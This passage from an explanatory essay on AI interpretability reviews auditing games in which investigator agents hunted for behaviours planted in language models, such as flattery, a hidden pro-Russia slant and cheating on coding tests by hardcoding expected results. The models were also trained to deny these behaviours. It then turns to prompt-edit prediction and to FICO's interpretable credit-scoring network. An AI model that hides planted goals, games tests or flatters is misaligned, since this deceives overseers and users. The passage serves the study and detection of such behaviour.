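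Sheshadri and colleagues extended the game to 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. Using only ordinary chat, it won 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which had a second language model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without access to the target's internals.

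Tools that read or altered the activations helped much less. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did slightly worse than agents with chat alone.

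Sometimes the agents had the evidence and missed it. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming tests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and didn't find the behaviour. An auditor who reads a built-in list of concepts could easily make the same mistake.

### Predicting the effect of a change

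Post-hoc tools have also failed to help predict behaviour on new inputs. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent looked for odd behaviour in language models' responses, edited the prompt, and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

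A second agent then had to predict from the original conversation whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools that read the model's activations, including sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders, did not improve its predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other only 0.6% of the time.

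With the last layer of a concept bottleneck, an auditor can calculate exactly how changing a concept's value affects the score. In the earlier example, the weight between "hooked beak" and species B is 3, so raising the beak value by 0.8 adds 2.4 to B's score. The auditor can't tell from the weight which changes to the photograph would raise the beak value. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to a model can run it on the edited prompt. Prediction is therefore most useful for choosing which of many possible edits to try.

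### The missing audit

No one appears to have published a blind audit of a language model that is explainable by design. In the closest test, Lai and colleagues' experts had little success picking out tampered bird records.

To test fairly whether a built-in explanation helps auditors, researchers would plant the same behaviour in an ordinary model and an explainable one of equal ability. A separate group of auditors would examine each model, with the same time and chat tools. Some models should have nothing planted in them, to show whether auditors report faults that aren't there.

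Steerling-8B is the most plausible candidate, since the weight-sparse transformers are too weak to hold a conversation. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) presents a platform built on an instruction-following version of Steerling-8B, and says it solves the problem of tracing outputs to the prompt or the training data. The trace to the training data doesn't establish causes, but it might help in an auditing game like Anthropic's, where success depended on finding the right documents.

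The concept labels may help less in finding a hidden loyalty, because nearly all of them are topics. A concept such as "Russian foreign policy" should be active in both balanced and slanted answers about Russia, so the auditor would still have to read the text to notice the slant.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

Credit scoring is a simpler case. Nalborski (2025), in *Making Interpretable Neural Networks More Explainable*, notes that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Europe require lenders to explain a refusal to the applicant, and that it is not enough to say an AI system rejected the application.

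These duties require reasons but not a particular kind of model. The GDPR requires "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues quote it. *Fairness by Design* (2025) observes that regulators increasingly want credit models to be fair and interpretable but don't prescribe a method. A lender could therefore try to meet these duties with post-hoc explanations of an ordinary network. Nalborski, who works for the credit-scoring company FICO, considers SHAP and LIME questionable for this purpose because they don't use the network's internals. FICO has applied for patents on its own alternative.

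FICO's network has a single layer of hidden features between the applicant's data and the score, and each hidden feature can use only two inputs. One feature combines the number of debts of $500 or more that went to a collection agency with the length of the applicant's credit history. The method sorts the effect of each input into three ranges, low, typical and high, so each feature has 3 × 3 = 9 states. Someone writes a reason for each state, such as "many collections and a short credit history". A feature with six inputs would have 3⁶ = 729 states, too many to write reasons for.

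Lenders usually give an applicant no more than three or four reasons for a decision. In an abstract, Zoldi and Nalborski (2025) explain that their training method therefore strengthens a few hidden features for each decision, so that only those need to work together to produce the score. They report no accuracy figures or tests with applicants.

The limit of two inputs is a constraint and holds for every applicant. The limit on reasons is less strict, because the remaining features still contribute to the score. Nalborski's slides illustrate this with six contributions:

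1.2, 2.3, 0.2, −0.9, −3.2, 0.1

The method ranks the six contributions by size, ignoring the sign, and reports the top three: −3.2, 2.3 and 1.2. These make up 85% of the total size of the contributions, but they add up to +0.3, while all six add up to −0.3. A high score means high risk in this example. If the network refused applicants with a total above zero, the three reported contributions would point to a refusal, while the complete model would approve the loan. The largest contribution, −3.2, also counts in the applicant's favour, so it can't be a reason for refusing.

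The numbers are only an illustration, and training is supposed to shrink the contributions that the reasons leave out. An auditor with access to the network can check whether training has done this by recomputing past decisions from the reported features alone and counting how many change. The auditor can also plot every hidden feature, since each depends on only two inputs, and look for one that penalises people for something the law forbids lenders to consider. The auditor would also need data about the applicants to check whether a permitted input stands in for race, as age and criminal history may do in the COMPAS data, because a plot won't show this.
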